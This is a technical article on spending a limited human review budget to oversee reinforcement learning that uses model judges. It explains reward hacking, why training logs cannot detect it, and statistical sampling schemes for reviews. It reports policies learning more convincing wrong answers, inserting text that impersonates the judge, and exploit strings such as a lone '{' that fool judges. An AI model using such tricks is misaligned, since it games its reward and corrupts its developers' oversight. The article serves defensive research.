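# Allocating a Limited Human Review Budget Across Model-Judged Training Loops

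## How training against a model judge goes wrong, and what human review adds

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes an output, something scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A computer can score a sum with a known answer, or a program with a thorough set of tests. Summaries of long documents and open-ended research have no such check, and people cannot read everything a model writes in training. Even the modest academic experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces more than ten thousand outputs, from 40 training steps of 256 outputs each.

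Developers therefore often use a second language model to do the scoring, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the second model may label preferences, which developers use to train a separate scoring model, or it may supply the reward directly. In the direct version, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and the model whose scores or accept/reject verdicts serve as the reward is called the *judge*.

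An *accepted error* is an output that the judge accepts although it fails the intended task, and the *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors. An isolated accepted error does little harm, but an *exploit*, a repeatable kind of accepted error that training reinforces, can do a lot of harm. *Reward hacking* occurs when exploits raise the reward while real performance stalls or falls. The natural safeguard is a *review*, a person's check of one judged output. There are never enough reviewers to check every output, so the choice of which outputs they check should be based on how these training loops fail.

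### One round of the loop

In self-play, one model both answers and judges. SSR-Zero, a machine-translation method described in the survey, switches the same pretrained model between the two roles. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a simpler version as a baseline, in which a frozen copy of the starting policy, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, marks each answer right or wrong.

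A round starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The policy writes a *group* of answers to it, commonly eight or sixteen. The judge reads the problem with one answer at a time, without an answer key, and accepts the answer (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). The training algorithm then computes each answer's *advantage* by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The advantage also sets how strong this effect is. The next round starts with a slightly different policy, whose answers may be new to the judge.

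The standard algorithm of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what that means for pass/fail rewards. If the judge accepts k answers out of G, then:

- each accepted answer has advantage √((G − k)/k);
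- each rejected answer has advantage −√(k/(G − k)).

If the judge accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets only +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. If it gives all eight the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

These formulas don't account for whether an answer is correct. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73, the same as a correct one, and the update makes any correct answer among the six rejected ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong but accepted, the group produces no update, so it does nothing to correct the policy.

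### Self-play on school mathematics

The cleanest measurement of the failure comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which ran self-play with Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each iteration, the policy answered 128 training questions four times each, and the same model graded every answer from 0 to 1 without a reference solution. A grade of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Zhou trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of group advantages. DPO takes pairs, here an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question, and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the other. To keep the policy's accuracy low, Zhou suppressed its reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring replies in a short fixed format.

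Neither policy nor judge ever saw the measuring instrument, an exact match against the known answers. This is a *trusted check*, an accurate automatic check that stands in for a human reviewer. No person reviewed anything in this study. (Trusted checks are usually too costly to run on every output. This one was cheap, and Zhou simply kept it hidden.)

After two iterations, the judge passed 93.8% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%. The share of answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

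A little arithmetic connects the two numbers. Write *a* for accuracy, FPR for the *false-positive rate* (the fraction of wrong outputs that the judge accepts) and FNR for the false-negative rate (the fraction of correct outputs that it rejects). The pass rate is a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR. Subtracting *a* leaves the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

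The judge was already very lenient before self-play, with a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of about 0.036. Its acceptance rate therefore exceeded true accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51, and about 72% of what it accepted was wrong. Self-play then raised the false-positive rate to 0.906, even in the most conservative of three runs, without changing accuracy.

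To test whether the judge had got worse or the answers had changed, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, while the number of wrong answers barely changed, so the later mistakes were more convincing. They were also shorter on average, cleanly laid out and arithmetically wrong, which is evidence against the idea that the policy was padding its answers. In a control run, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded exact match instead of the judge's verdict. The gap did not change and accuracy rose by about three points, so the problem came from the reward rather than DPO.

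Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. Zhou compared this ceiling with the gap after self-play in several settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before self-play | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after self-play | False-positive rate after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| GSM8K, 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
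| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems), 4B model, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions), 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not given |

Little hacking appeared in the high-accuracy settings because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. On GSM-Plus, it still accepted 54% of them. A benchmark's reputation for difficulty is not a reliable guide to the risk either. On hard competition problems, with reasoning allowed, the 4B model scored 0.637 and the gap before training was only 0.086. The risk depends on how often the policy being trained fails on the prompts being used, and in a loop without an answer key, nobody knows that rate until someone checks some outputs.

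Hacking also did not happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs with the same settings. The effect was weaker with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, apparently because that model accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers to begin with.

The setting is artificial. The 4B judge gets 93% of these problems right when it solves them itself. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, against 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute. A panel of judges from three model families accepted more than half. Developers with a task like this one should use the write-first method and save human review for other work. But the method requires a judge that can solve the task and an answer that a computer can match exactly, and many tasks that developers give to model judges have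 no such answer.

The pattern also appears when the policy isn't handicapped. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics with its reasoning intact. The reward was the fraction of eight votes it received from a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Reward kept climbing, but accuracy peaked near 73% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less. The policy had started inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, at a rate of about 90% by 30% of the way through training. An automatic answer check again measured accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues point out that without one, a developer could not tell when the hacking began or which saved version of the model was best.

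Training against a flawed checker does not always go wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models for 400 steps against a fixed test suite with known holes, rather than a model judge. The suite rewarded wrong programs throughout, yet their share did not grow, and the models finished within a quarter of a point of others trained against better tests. A mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) may explain this. In that model, if the error rates stay fixed and the checker accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones, the wrong outputs die out and the checker's errors only slow training. Zhou's judge met the second condition at the start, accepting 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, but its error rates did not stay fixed. By the end it accepted 91% of wrong answers, because training had found wrong answers that it was more likely to accept.

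Which tasks enter training also matters. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied self-play in which the model invents its own tasks and is rewarded when its answers agree with each other. When any task could enter training, the gap between reward and accuracy approached 1.0 within about 200 steps. A filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice kept the gap near zero under the same reward.

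### What the training logs cannot settle

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that monitoring training logs cannot, in general, replace human review. The paper is about automatic verifiers, but the proof applies to any fixed judge that accepts or rejects outputs. The result holds even when the log contains every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

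Training logs can be identical in two hypothetical worlds, one where everything the judge accepts is correct and another where some of it is wrong. This happens if both worlds have the same prompts, starting policy, judge and random numbers. The policy then writes the same output for the first prompt in both. The judge's verdict depends on the text and not on whether it is correct, so the verdict and the resulting update are also the same. Both worlds therefore enter the next step with the same policy, and this repeats until training ends.

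A monitor that reads only the log must respond the same way in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the clean world or misses the errors in the flawed one. A longer log does not help. Neither does adding randomness to the monitor, since its chance of detecting real errors then equals its chance of a false alarm.

Even a developer who knows that accepted errors exist can't tell from the logs which accepted outputs are wrong. Moya and colleagues show this by comparing two worlds that have the same logs but opposite labels, so every accepted output that is correct in one is wrong in the other. Any guess the monitor makes about an accepted output is therefore right in only one of the two worlds. The logs alone are also not enough to repair training, because an update that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct outputs rarer in the other.

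The pass rate can rise while the fraction of outputs that are both accepted and correct falls. If *p* is the pass rate and *q* is the hacked share of accepted outputs, that fraction is p × (1 − q). When *p* goes from 60% to 80% and *q* goes from 20% to 50%, it falls from 48% to 40%. The log records *p* but not *q*. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, reward rose whether the hacked share started at 10%, 30% or 50%, but correctness improved in the 10% case, rose and then fell in the 30% case, and fell throughout in the 50% case. They also trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits, using a deliberately poor check that looked only at the last two digits. After training with GRPO, 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts were accepted and 2.2% were correct.

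The proofs assume that the judge stays fixed, that it accepts every correct output, and that the log contains no information about correctness apart from the judge's verdicts. Moya and colleagues note that the monitor still fails if the judge rejects some correct outputs. Their analysis excludes a judge that changes during training, as it may in self-play. The matching-logs argument seems to hold in that case too, provided the judge learns only from the log, because the judge would then change in the same way in both worlds.

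The result depends heavily on the assumption about outside knowledge. Moya and colleagues rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth turns out to be, but they don't show that every monitor fails on every task. Anyone who knows arithmetic, for example, can dismiss a world in which 7 × 8 is 54. Logs can give useful warnings too. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the self-assigned reward and the policy's distance from its starting point both jumped just as accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. An engineer who stopped the run then would have been right, but she would have been relying on a belief about how real learning usually looks. She would have had less evidence of a problem with Zhou's tidy wrong sums. Reviewing an output doesn't require such a belief, because the review eliminates every world in which that output has the opposite label.

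### Three jobs for a review

Developers use human review to estimate the judge's error rate, detect new exploits, and correct the reward. An output may be worth reviewing for one of these purposes but not another.

Estimating an error rate calls for random selection, under a rule that fixes each output's *inclusion probability*, the chance of review, in advance. Random reviews of accepted outputs estimate the hacked share. Multiplied by the pass rate, which the log supplies, that gives (1 − a) × FPR, the larger part of the gap formula. The remaining part, a × FNR, needs reviews of rejected outputs. In Zhou's main setting it was below 0.01, so with a judge that lenient nearly all the effort belongs on the accepted pile. (The *audit rate* is the fraction of accepted outputs that people review.)

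The sample also has to be fresh. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that was tuned on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreed with them only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories. Even an estimate from a properly random sample becomes outdated, since the false-positive rate in Zhou's study moved by 25 points in two iterations.

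Reviewers looking for an exploit don't need a representative sample, because one confirmed case may be enough. It makes sense to look where exploits are likely to be, among outputs that judges dispute or that earn surprisingly high rewards. Reviewers have to notice that a trick recurs, not just mark one answer wrong. Somebody reading a few outputs from Kenton and colleagues' policy would have spotted the fake judge's remarks quickly. Zhou's accepted errors had no such recognizable pattern. They would have appeared as a rising rate of ordinary-looking mistakes, which reviewers would need random sampling to detect.

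The trainer corrects the reward by replacing the judge's verdict with the reviewer's before the update. The value of a label then depends on how much it changes the update. In a group of eight answers, a wrong answer that the judge accepted has an advantage of +1.73 if the judge accepted two answers in total, and +0.58 if it accepted six. Li and colleagues stress that choosing the reward for a caught error is a separate decision. Moya and colleagues derive their own correction from audit labels.

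These purposes conflict. If reviewers examine the hundred most suspicious outputs and find sixty errors that the judge accepted, the share of hacked outputs across the whole loop could be 60% or 2%. Reweighting by inclusion probabilities can correct the estimate, but only if every accepted output had some chance of review.

All three jobs also assume that the label is right. Zhang examined 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed a far larger set. Under written rules that people adjudicated, only 48% were verifiably wrong code. A developer who used the larger test set as a trusted check would have counted all 2,821 as accepted errors.

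## Uniform spot checks

The simplest way to choose outputs for review is to select each one at random, with the same probability (say, 3%), when the judge accepts it. The fraction of selected outputs that the reviewers mark wrong is an estimate of the hacked share.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, shows why spot checks have to be drawn at random. Two language models judged whether an agent had cheated, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, especially those where the judges had disagreed. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 clear cases. That 76% is compatible with almost any accuracy across all runs, and the paper does not present it as an unbiased estimate.

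### How many reviews an estimate needs

Suppose reviewers check 300 random accepted outputs and find nothing wrong. If the true hacked share is q, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives 0.99%, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by n is a good approximation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial has an adverse event. In a run with 10,000 accepted outputs, finding no errors in 300 reviews is compatible with about 100 accepted errors.

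Measuring a hacked share takes more reviews than showing that it is small. To estimate a share q to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / d²

reviews. For a share of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or 457 reviews. Halving the margin to one point raises the number to 1,825. A share near 50% needs 2,401 reviews for the original 2-point margin, so a developer with no idea of the share should plan for more than 457.

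The number of outputs in the loop hardly affects how many reviews are needed. The 457 reviews are enough for twenty thousand accepted outputs or twenty million. If the judge had accepted all 10,240 outputs in Li and colleagues' experiment, the correction for a finite pool would reduce the requirement only to 438. Measuring a huge loop therefore takes about as much reviewer effort as measuring a small one, as long as the outputs are equally hard to review.

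These calculations assume a fixed hacked share and independent draws, and training can violate both assumptions. If the share is zero in the first half of a run and 10% in the second, reviews spread evenly over the run will estimate it at 5%, although it was never 5%. A developer who wants a separate estimate for each quarter of the run needs about 457 reviews per quarter.

Reviews are not independent if reviewers read whole groups to save time. Eight answers to one prompt often share a mistake, so a developer may learn little more from eight reviews of one group than from two or three reviews of different groups. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated a similar problem by comparing eight systems of equal ability on coding tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false difference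 in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis allowed for the shared repositories. Drawing single outputs from across the pool mostly avoids this problem.

Another mistake is checking the estimate after every review and acting as soon as it looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 episodes and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each episode. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for continuous inspection, did so in 99.5%. But its guarantee requires a stable success rate, so it doesn't apply to a policy that is still being updated in training.

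A cruder remedy is to schedule the looks in advance, draw a fresh sample for each and use a higher confidence level for all of them. With ten looks at 99.5% confidence each, the chance that any interval is wrong is at most 5%. However, the bound is looser. After 300 clean reviews, the upper limit on the hacked share is about 1.75% instead of 1%.

### Adding the judge's scores to the reviews

So far the estimate has used only the reviewed outputs, although the judge has scored all the others too. Those scores are biased, but reviews can measure the bias. Write G for the judge's score of an output, H for the human score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and π for the output's inclusion probability. Each output then contributes

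- G, if nobody reviews it;
- G + (H − G)/π, if somebody does.

The average of these contributions over all outputs estimates the policy's true accuracy. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, for an average score of 0.90. Reviewers check 100 outputs, each chosen with probability 0.1. They agree with the judge on 50 and reject the other 50, all of which the judge had accepted. Each disagreement adds a correction of (0 − 1)/0.1 = −10, for a total of −500. The estimate is (900 − 500)/1,000, or 0.40.

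The method is unbiased however often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong output. With a one-in-ten chance of review, the output contributes 1 if nobody reviews it and 1 − 10 = −9 if somebody does. Its average contribution is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is its true score. The same cancellation works for every output, whatever the judge's score. More judge errors only make the estimate noisier, because they produce more of these large corrections.

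*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. It is right on average across random draws, but any one draw can be well off. Every output needs a known, non-zero chance of being sampled. Reviewers' mistakes also carry over into the estimate. If they wrongly fail 3% of good outputs, a true hacked share of 5% will look like almost 8%, however many outputs they read.

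An older method is to measure the judge's error rates once, on a labelled sample, and use them to correct every later pass rate. Rearranging the pass-rate formula for Zhou's self-play experiment gives

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction is noisier than the judge-plus-review estimate, even with fresh labels. Stale labels can make the correction useless. A developer who combined the error rates of Zhou's judge from before self-play with its pass rate afterwards would estimate an accuracy of (0.938 − 0.651)/0.313, or 92%, when the real figure was 20%.

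For the same reason, a judge's error rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that using the same error rates for all agents biased one agent's estimated success rate by 0.245 and never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts. Combining random audits with the judge's verdicts kept the bias below 0.003. In a separate simulation, where the judge's reliability varied across 48 kinds of task, auditing a random 12% of episodes gave an average error of about 0.02, while measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of task gave 0.077, even with 4,800 labels. The labels in these simulations did not come from live reviewers, so the results support the statistical methods but don't show how well people would review.

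### How many reviews the judge can save

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the estimator into a planning rule. Let n* be the number of reviews that a study would need without a judge, N the number of outputs that the judge scores, and ρ² the squared correlation between judge and human scores. The study then needs

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − ρ²)]

reviews for the same precision. With a target of 200, a ρ² of 0.70 and 2,000 judged outputs, that is 2,000/31, or 65 reviews. More judging brings diminishing returns, because n can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

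A ρ² of 0.70 is optimistic when the judge is no more accurate than the policy it evaluates. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that with such an accept/reject judge, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the labels needed by more than half. In Kim's formula, that limits ρ² to 0.5. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones. They also show that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of outputs can overstate a model's accuracy by 15 points if all its mistakes are wrong outputs marked correct.

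Exploitation reduces the savings further because it leaves the judge's scores almost useless for measuring accuracy. Zhou's error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.08 before self-play, so Kim's 200 reviews could fall to 184 at best. After self-play, ρ² is at most about 0.02, even assuming the judge accepted every correct answer, so at least 196 reviews would be needed.

Kim warns that a pilot study that overestimates ρ² will leave the main study with too few reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The warning matters more in training, because what the policy learns may push ρ² below the pilot's estimate. Suppose a developer plans for a ρ² of 0.70 and buys 65 reviews, but ρ² then drops to 0.08. The estimate will be only as precise as one from 70 ordinary reviews, instead of 200. It will still be unbiased, and its calculated margin of error will widen, so the developer can see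 the loss of precision.

An accept/reject judge gives every accepted output the same score, so its verdicts can't help separate the good ones from the bad. Estimating the hacked share directly therefore still takes 457 reviews in the earlier example. To reduce that number, the developer needs a signal that varies among accepted outputs, such as a graded score or a second judge's opinion.

### The cost-optimal fixed rate

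Kim's rule starts from a target precision. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start from a budget, and ask what fraction of judged outputs people should review to get the most precise estimate. Spending more on reviews leaves less for judging further outputs. If every output has the same chance of review, the best rate is

rate = √[ (judge cost / human cost) × MSE / (variance of human score − MSE) ]

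MSE is the mean squared difference between judge and human scores. For accept/reject verdicts, it is the fraction of outputs on which they disagree. The variance of a right/wrong human score is a(1 − a), where a is the policy's accuracy.

Suppose a judge's verdict costs a thousandth as much as a human review, the policy is right half the time (variance 0.25), and the judge disagrees with people on 10% of outputs. The human review rate is then √(0.001 × 0.10/0.15), or about 2.6%. With a budget worth 300 human reviews, the developer would run the judge on about 11,200 outputs and have people review 289 of them. The accuracy estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points, compared with 5.7 points for 300 human reviews and no judge. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 695 human reviews.

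The formula applies only when the MSE is below the variance by at least a small margin, which depends on the judge's cost. Otherwise the optimal rate is 100%. Zhou's judge was already over that limit before self-play, with a disagreement rate (its MSE) of 0.52 and a variance of 0.17. After self-play, the variance was 0.16 and the disagreement rate was at least 0.73, because it can't be smaller than the gap between pass rate and accuracy.

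A rate of 100% means that the developer should ignore the judge's scores and use the entire budget for human labels. It doesn't mean reviewing the whole training run, so a developer with a budget of 300 reviews still does only 300. The tuned version of the estimator, which multiplies the judge's score by a weight chosen to minimize the noise, could be slightly more precise, but the best weight for a judge this bad is close to zero.

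The formula requires the MSE and the variance. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested borrowing these values from a related dataset and estimating them by reviewing each of the first 200 outputs. They report that the fixed rate gave substantially better estimates than expensive labels alone, for the same budget, throughout their experiments. One of their main datasets, on whether answers are correct and supported by a cited document, used human labels. The other, a comparison of two chatbots, used repeated votes by a stronger language model instead of a human reviewer. The systems under evaluation stayed fixed in both cases, whereas a training loop would need to refresh the 200 labels as the policy changed.

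Training also differs from these evaluations because the judge already scores every output to compute the reward, so its verdicts add no cost for the evaluator. With a judge cost of zero, the formula gives a rate of zero, which means that the reviews should be spread over as many judged outputs as possible. The budget still determines the number of reviews. For 300 reviews and 10,000 outputs, the rate is 3%. The formula is more useful when judging adds expense, for instance if the developer generates fresh test outputs or adds a more expensive judge. Human review should continue even when judging is cheap. A theorem in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that reliable inference requires continued human sampling unless the judge is perfect.

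More fundamentally, the rate is optimal for estimating an average but can be a bad choice for catching a new exploit. The better the judge has looked so far, the lower the review rate the formula gives. If the judge disagreed with people on 1% of outputs instead of 10%, the rate in the example would fall from 2.6% to 0.65%. Suppose the policy then discovers a trick and uses it in 50 accepted outputs. Reviewers have a 73% chance of seeing at least one of them at the higher rate, but only 28% at the lower rate. Missing all 50 would barely affect the estimated average, but it could do a lot of damage to the training run, depending on how fast the trick spreads.

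### Finding exploits with uniform checks

A major strength of uniform checks is that they don't require reviewers to predict where exploits will occur. An accepted error is equally likely to be reviewed whatever its reward, and whether or not other judges would dispute it. The policy can't learn to avoid selection, because nothing it writes affects which outputs are selected. This protection matters most for exploits that nobody has thought of and for errors like Zhou's plausible but wrong sums.

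When exploits are rare, most spot checks find nothing. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a small model before reinforcement learning. They looked for 14 families of known tricks, such as answering with a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", which some judges accept as correct. Only 19 answers used any of these tricks. A random sample of 300 answers would have had about a 3% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would have required about 27,600 reviews. Reviewing only accepted answers would improve the odds, but not by enough. Software is better for finding tricks that somebody has already described. Lyu and colleagues found all 19 answers with simple pattern-matching rules.

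Uniform spot checks are more likely to catch a trick once training starts to reinforce it. In these experiments, the tricks occurred naturally too rarely for exploitation to develop, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the model's fine-tuning data. They defined the onset of exploitation as a sustained rise of at least five percentage points in accepted errors of a given kind. Before onset, each trick that training went on to exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At a uniform audit rate of 2.6%, reviewers would on average have seen between 6 and 21 examples of each by then, enough to recognize a lone "{" but perhaps not a subtler trick.

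Other sampling methods can also get more information from each label when the aim is to measure the judge. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven alternatives to random selection in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, and the best improved the precision of a standard measure of judge–human agreement by up to 41%. That measure covers agreement across the whole sample, so the gain may not carry over to a rare exploit.

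Uniform selection looks weakest when reviews are used to correct the reward. Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems, using an automatic trusted check in place of reviewers. Their starting policy hacked in about a quarter of its outputs. They checked a random third of the accepted programs and penalized every hack they caught. Late in training, between 36% and 56% of all outputs were still hacks, depending on the run and on whether they sampled single programs or whole groups. With the same penalty and budget rule, starting with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers brought hacking close to zero and used about half as many checks.

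## Reviewing where judges are uncertain or disagree

Uniform spot checks mostly review correct verdicts. If 5% of accepted outputs are errors, 300 random reviews will find about 15 of them. A developer who knew which verdicts were doubtful could use the same 300 reviews to find more errors or to measure the hacked share more precisely. Judges tend to be wrong more often when they are unsure or when other judges contradict them, so uncertainty and disagreement can help identify doubtful verdicts on ordinary outputs. These signals are much less dependable against an exploit, because training favours the outputs that the judge accepts most reliably.

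### Signs of a doubtful verdict

The easiest clue to obtain is the judge's confidence. A developer can ask the judge to state the probability that its verdict is right, or she can read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words, such as 98% for "accept" and 2% for "reject". *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. Where the word probabilities strongly favoured the first answer, at 98% on average, that answer was better only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities were closer to the truth, averaging 88% where the first answer was better 76% of the time. Landesberg's explanation is that a model that must reply with just "A" or "B" is nearly certain of its choice by the time it writes the letter, even when the choice is wrong.

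If the judge gives scores, the margin between the top two answers is another possible measure of confidence. It failed in Landesberg's main experiment, where GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and in a sample of 500 prompts the top two answers tied 99% of the time, making the margin zero.

A developer can also give the judge the same output several times and see how much the verdicts vary. Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times, and separately asked it for a 95% interval around its score, to find the quarter of prompts where a trusted label would most improve the choice among the four answers. The trusted labels were reference scores supplied with the dataset, not fresh human reviews. Choosing prompts by the width of the interval captured 26% of the possible gain over random selection, compared with 5% for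 the margin. Repeated scoring did about as well as interval width. The intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so they were too narrow, but their relative widths were still informative.

The judge made, if anything, slightly fewer mistakes on prompts with variable scores, but those mistakes did more harm. Reviewing these prompts therefore suits a developer who wants to pick the best of several answers, but it is less useful for finding as many accepted errors as possible.

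If a judge makes the same mistake every time, a panel of different judges can expose it where rerunning that judge can't, provided that at least one panel member judges the output correctly. The developer sends the outputs on which the panel disagrees to human reviewers. This takes more computation than asking one judge for its confidence, but it takes reviewer time only when someone reads a disputed output.

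### The square-root rule

Suppose one of these signals gives an estimate, u, of the judge's expected squared error on each output. For accept/reject verdicts, u is the estimated chance that the verdict is wrong. The developer still has to decide how much more often people should review outputs with a large u.

For the estimator that combines judge scores with reviews, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance over T outputs as

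variance = (1/T) × [Var(H) − E(u) + E(u/π)]

where H is the human score, π is the inclusion probability and E is the average over outputs. Only the last term depends on which outputs people review. Raising π slightly for one output reduces that term at a rate of u/π². If the rate is higher for one output than for another, the developer can lower the variance by moving some review probability to the first. At the optimum, u/π² is the same for every output, so π is proportional to √u. An output that is four times as likely to be misjudged gets twice the chance of review.

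For example, suppose a judge has accepted 10,000 outputs and people can review 300. A signal marks 1,000 outputs as risky, and 36% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The square roots of these error rates are 0.6 and 0.1, so risky outputs get six times the chance of review, 12% against 2%. On average, people review 120 risky outputs and 180 others. The estimated hacked share has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points if every output had a 3% chance of review. Uniform checks would take about 600 reviews to reach the same 1.7-point margin.

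The inclusion probability can't exceed 1. With 3,000 reviews instead of 300, the rule would assign each risky output a probability of 1.2, so people would review all 1,000 risky outputs and use the remaining 2,000 reviews on 22% of the other 9,000 outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues add this cap to an earlier version of the rule. When judging also costs money, they choose where the cap applies and the overall review rate to get the lowest variance for the budget.

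Without the cap, the rule changes the review term by a factor of

(E√u)² / E(u)

compared with a uniform rate. The factor is 0.5 in the example. It is 1 when u is the same for every output, and the rule then reduces to a uniform rate. Targeting therefore helps only if the judge's errors are unevenly spread.

The developer must also be able to predict where the errors are. Suppose the signal in the example does not predict errors, so the 1,000 outputs marked risky are no riskier than the others. People still review them six times as often, and the variance is 38% higher than with uniform review. The 300 reviews give only about as much precision as 218 uniform ones. The estimate remains unbiased, but an error among the other outputs has only a 2% chance of review, so each one that people find produces a correction of −50.

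Real signals often separate outputs less sharply than the one in the example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. The panel was unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9% of them. Its overall accuracy was 72.0%, so the majority was wrong on about 37% of the split questions. Although these error rates differ fourfold, the square-root rule would review the split questions only twice as often as the unanimous ones, which would reduce the number of reviews needed to estimate the panel's error rate by only about 7%.

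The square root applies when the goal is to estimate the number of errors. A developer who only wants to catch as many errors as possible should instead review the outputs with the largest u first. On Kohli's questions, reviewing only split votes would find an error 37% of the time, compared with 28% for random selection.

### Evidence that targeting works

The most impressive savings come from correcting training labels. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o first chooses the better of two answers for every pair in a large dataset. The researchers train a reward model, a separate scoring model, on those choices and look for pairs where its scores contradict GPT-4o's choice or barely support it. They automatically reverse the choices that the scores contradict most strongly, get human labels for the next most doubtful pairs, and train a new reward model on the improved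 data.

With human labels for 6% of the pairs in a dataset of chatbot conversations, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen labels in the first dataset and 5.3 times in the second. When Xu and colleagues trained language models on the improved data, another model judged them slightly better than models trained on human labels for every pair.

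Selection alone does not explain these gains. The method also counts each human label four times and removes many of the doubtful machine labels from the training data. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, Xu and colleagues turned off both steps but kept the targeted human labels. After five rounds, accuracy on the chatbot dataset rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random baseline appears to have simply mixed human labels with GPT-4o's, so comparing the full method with that baseline doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right pairs.

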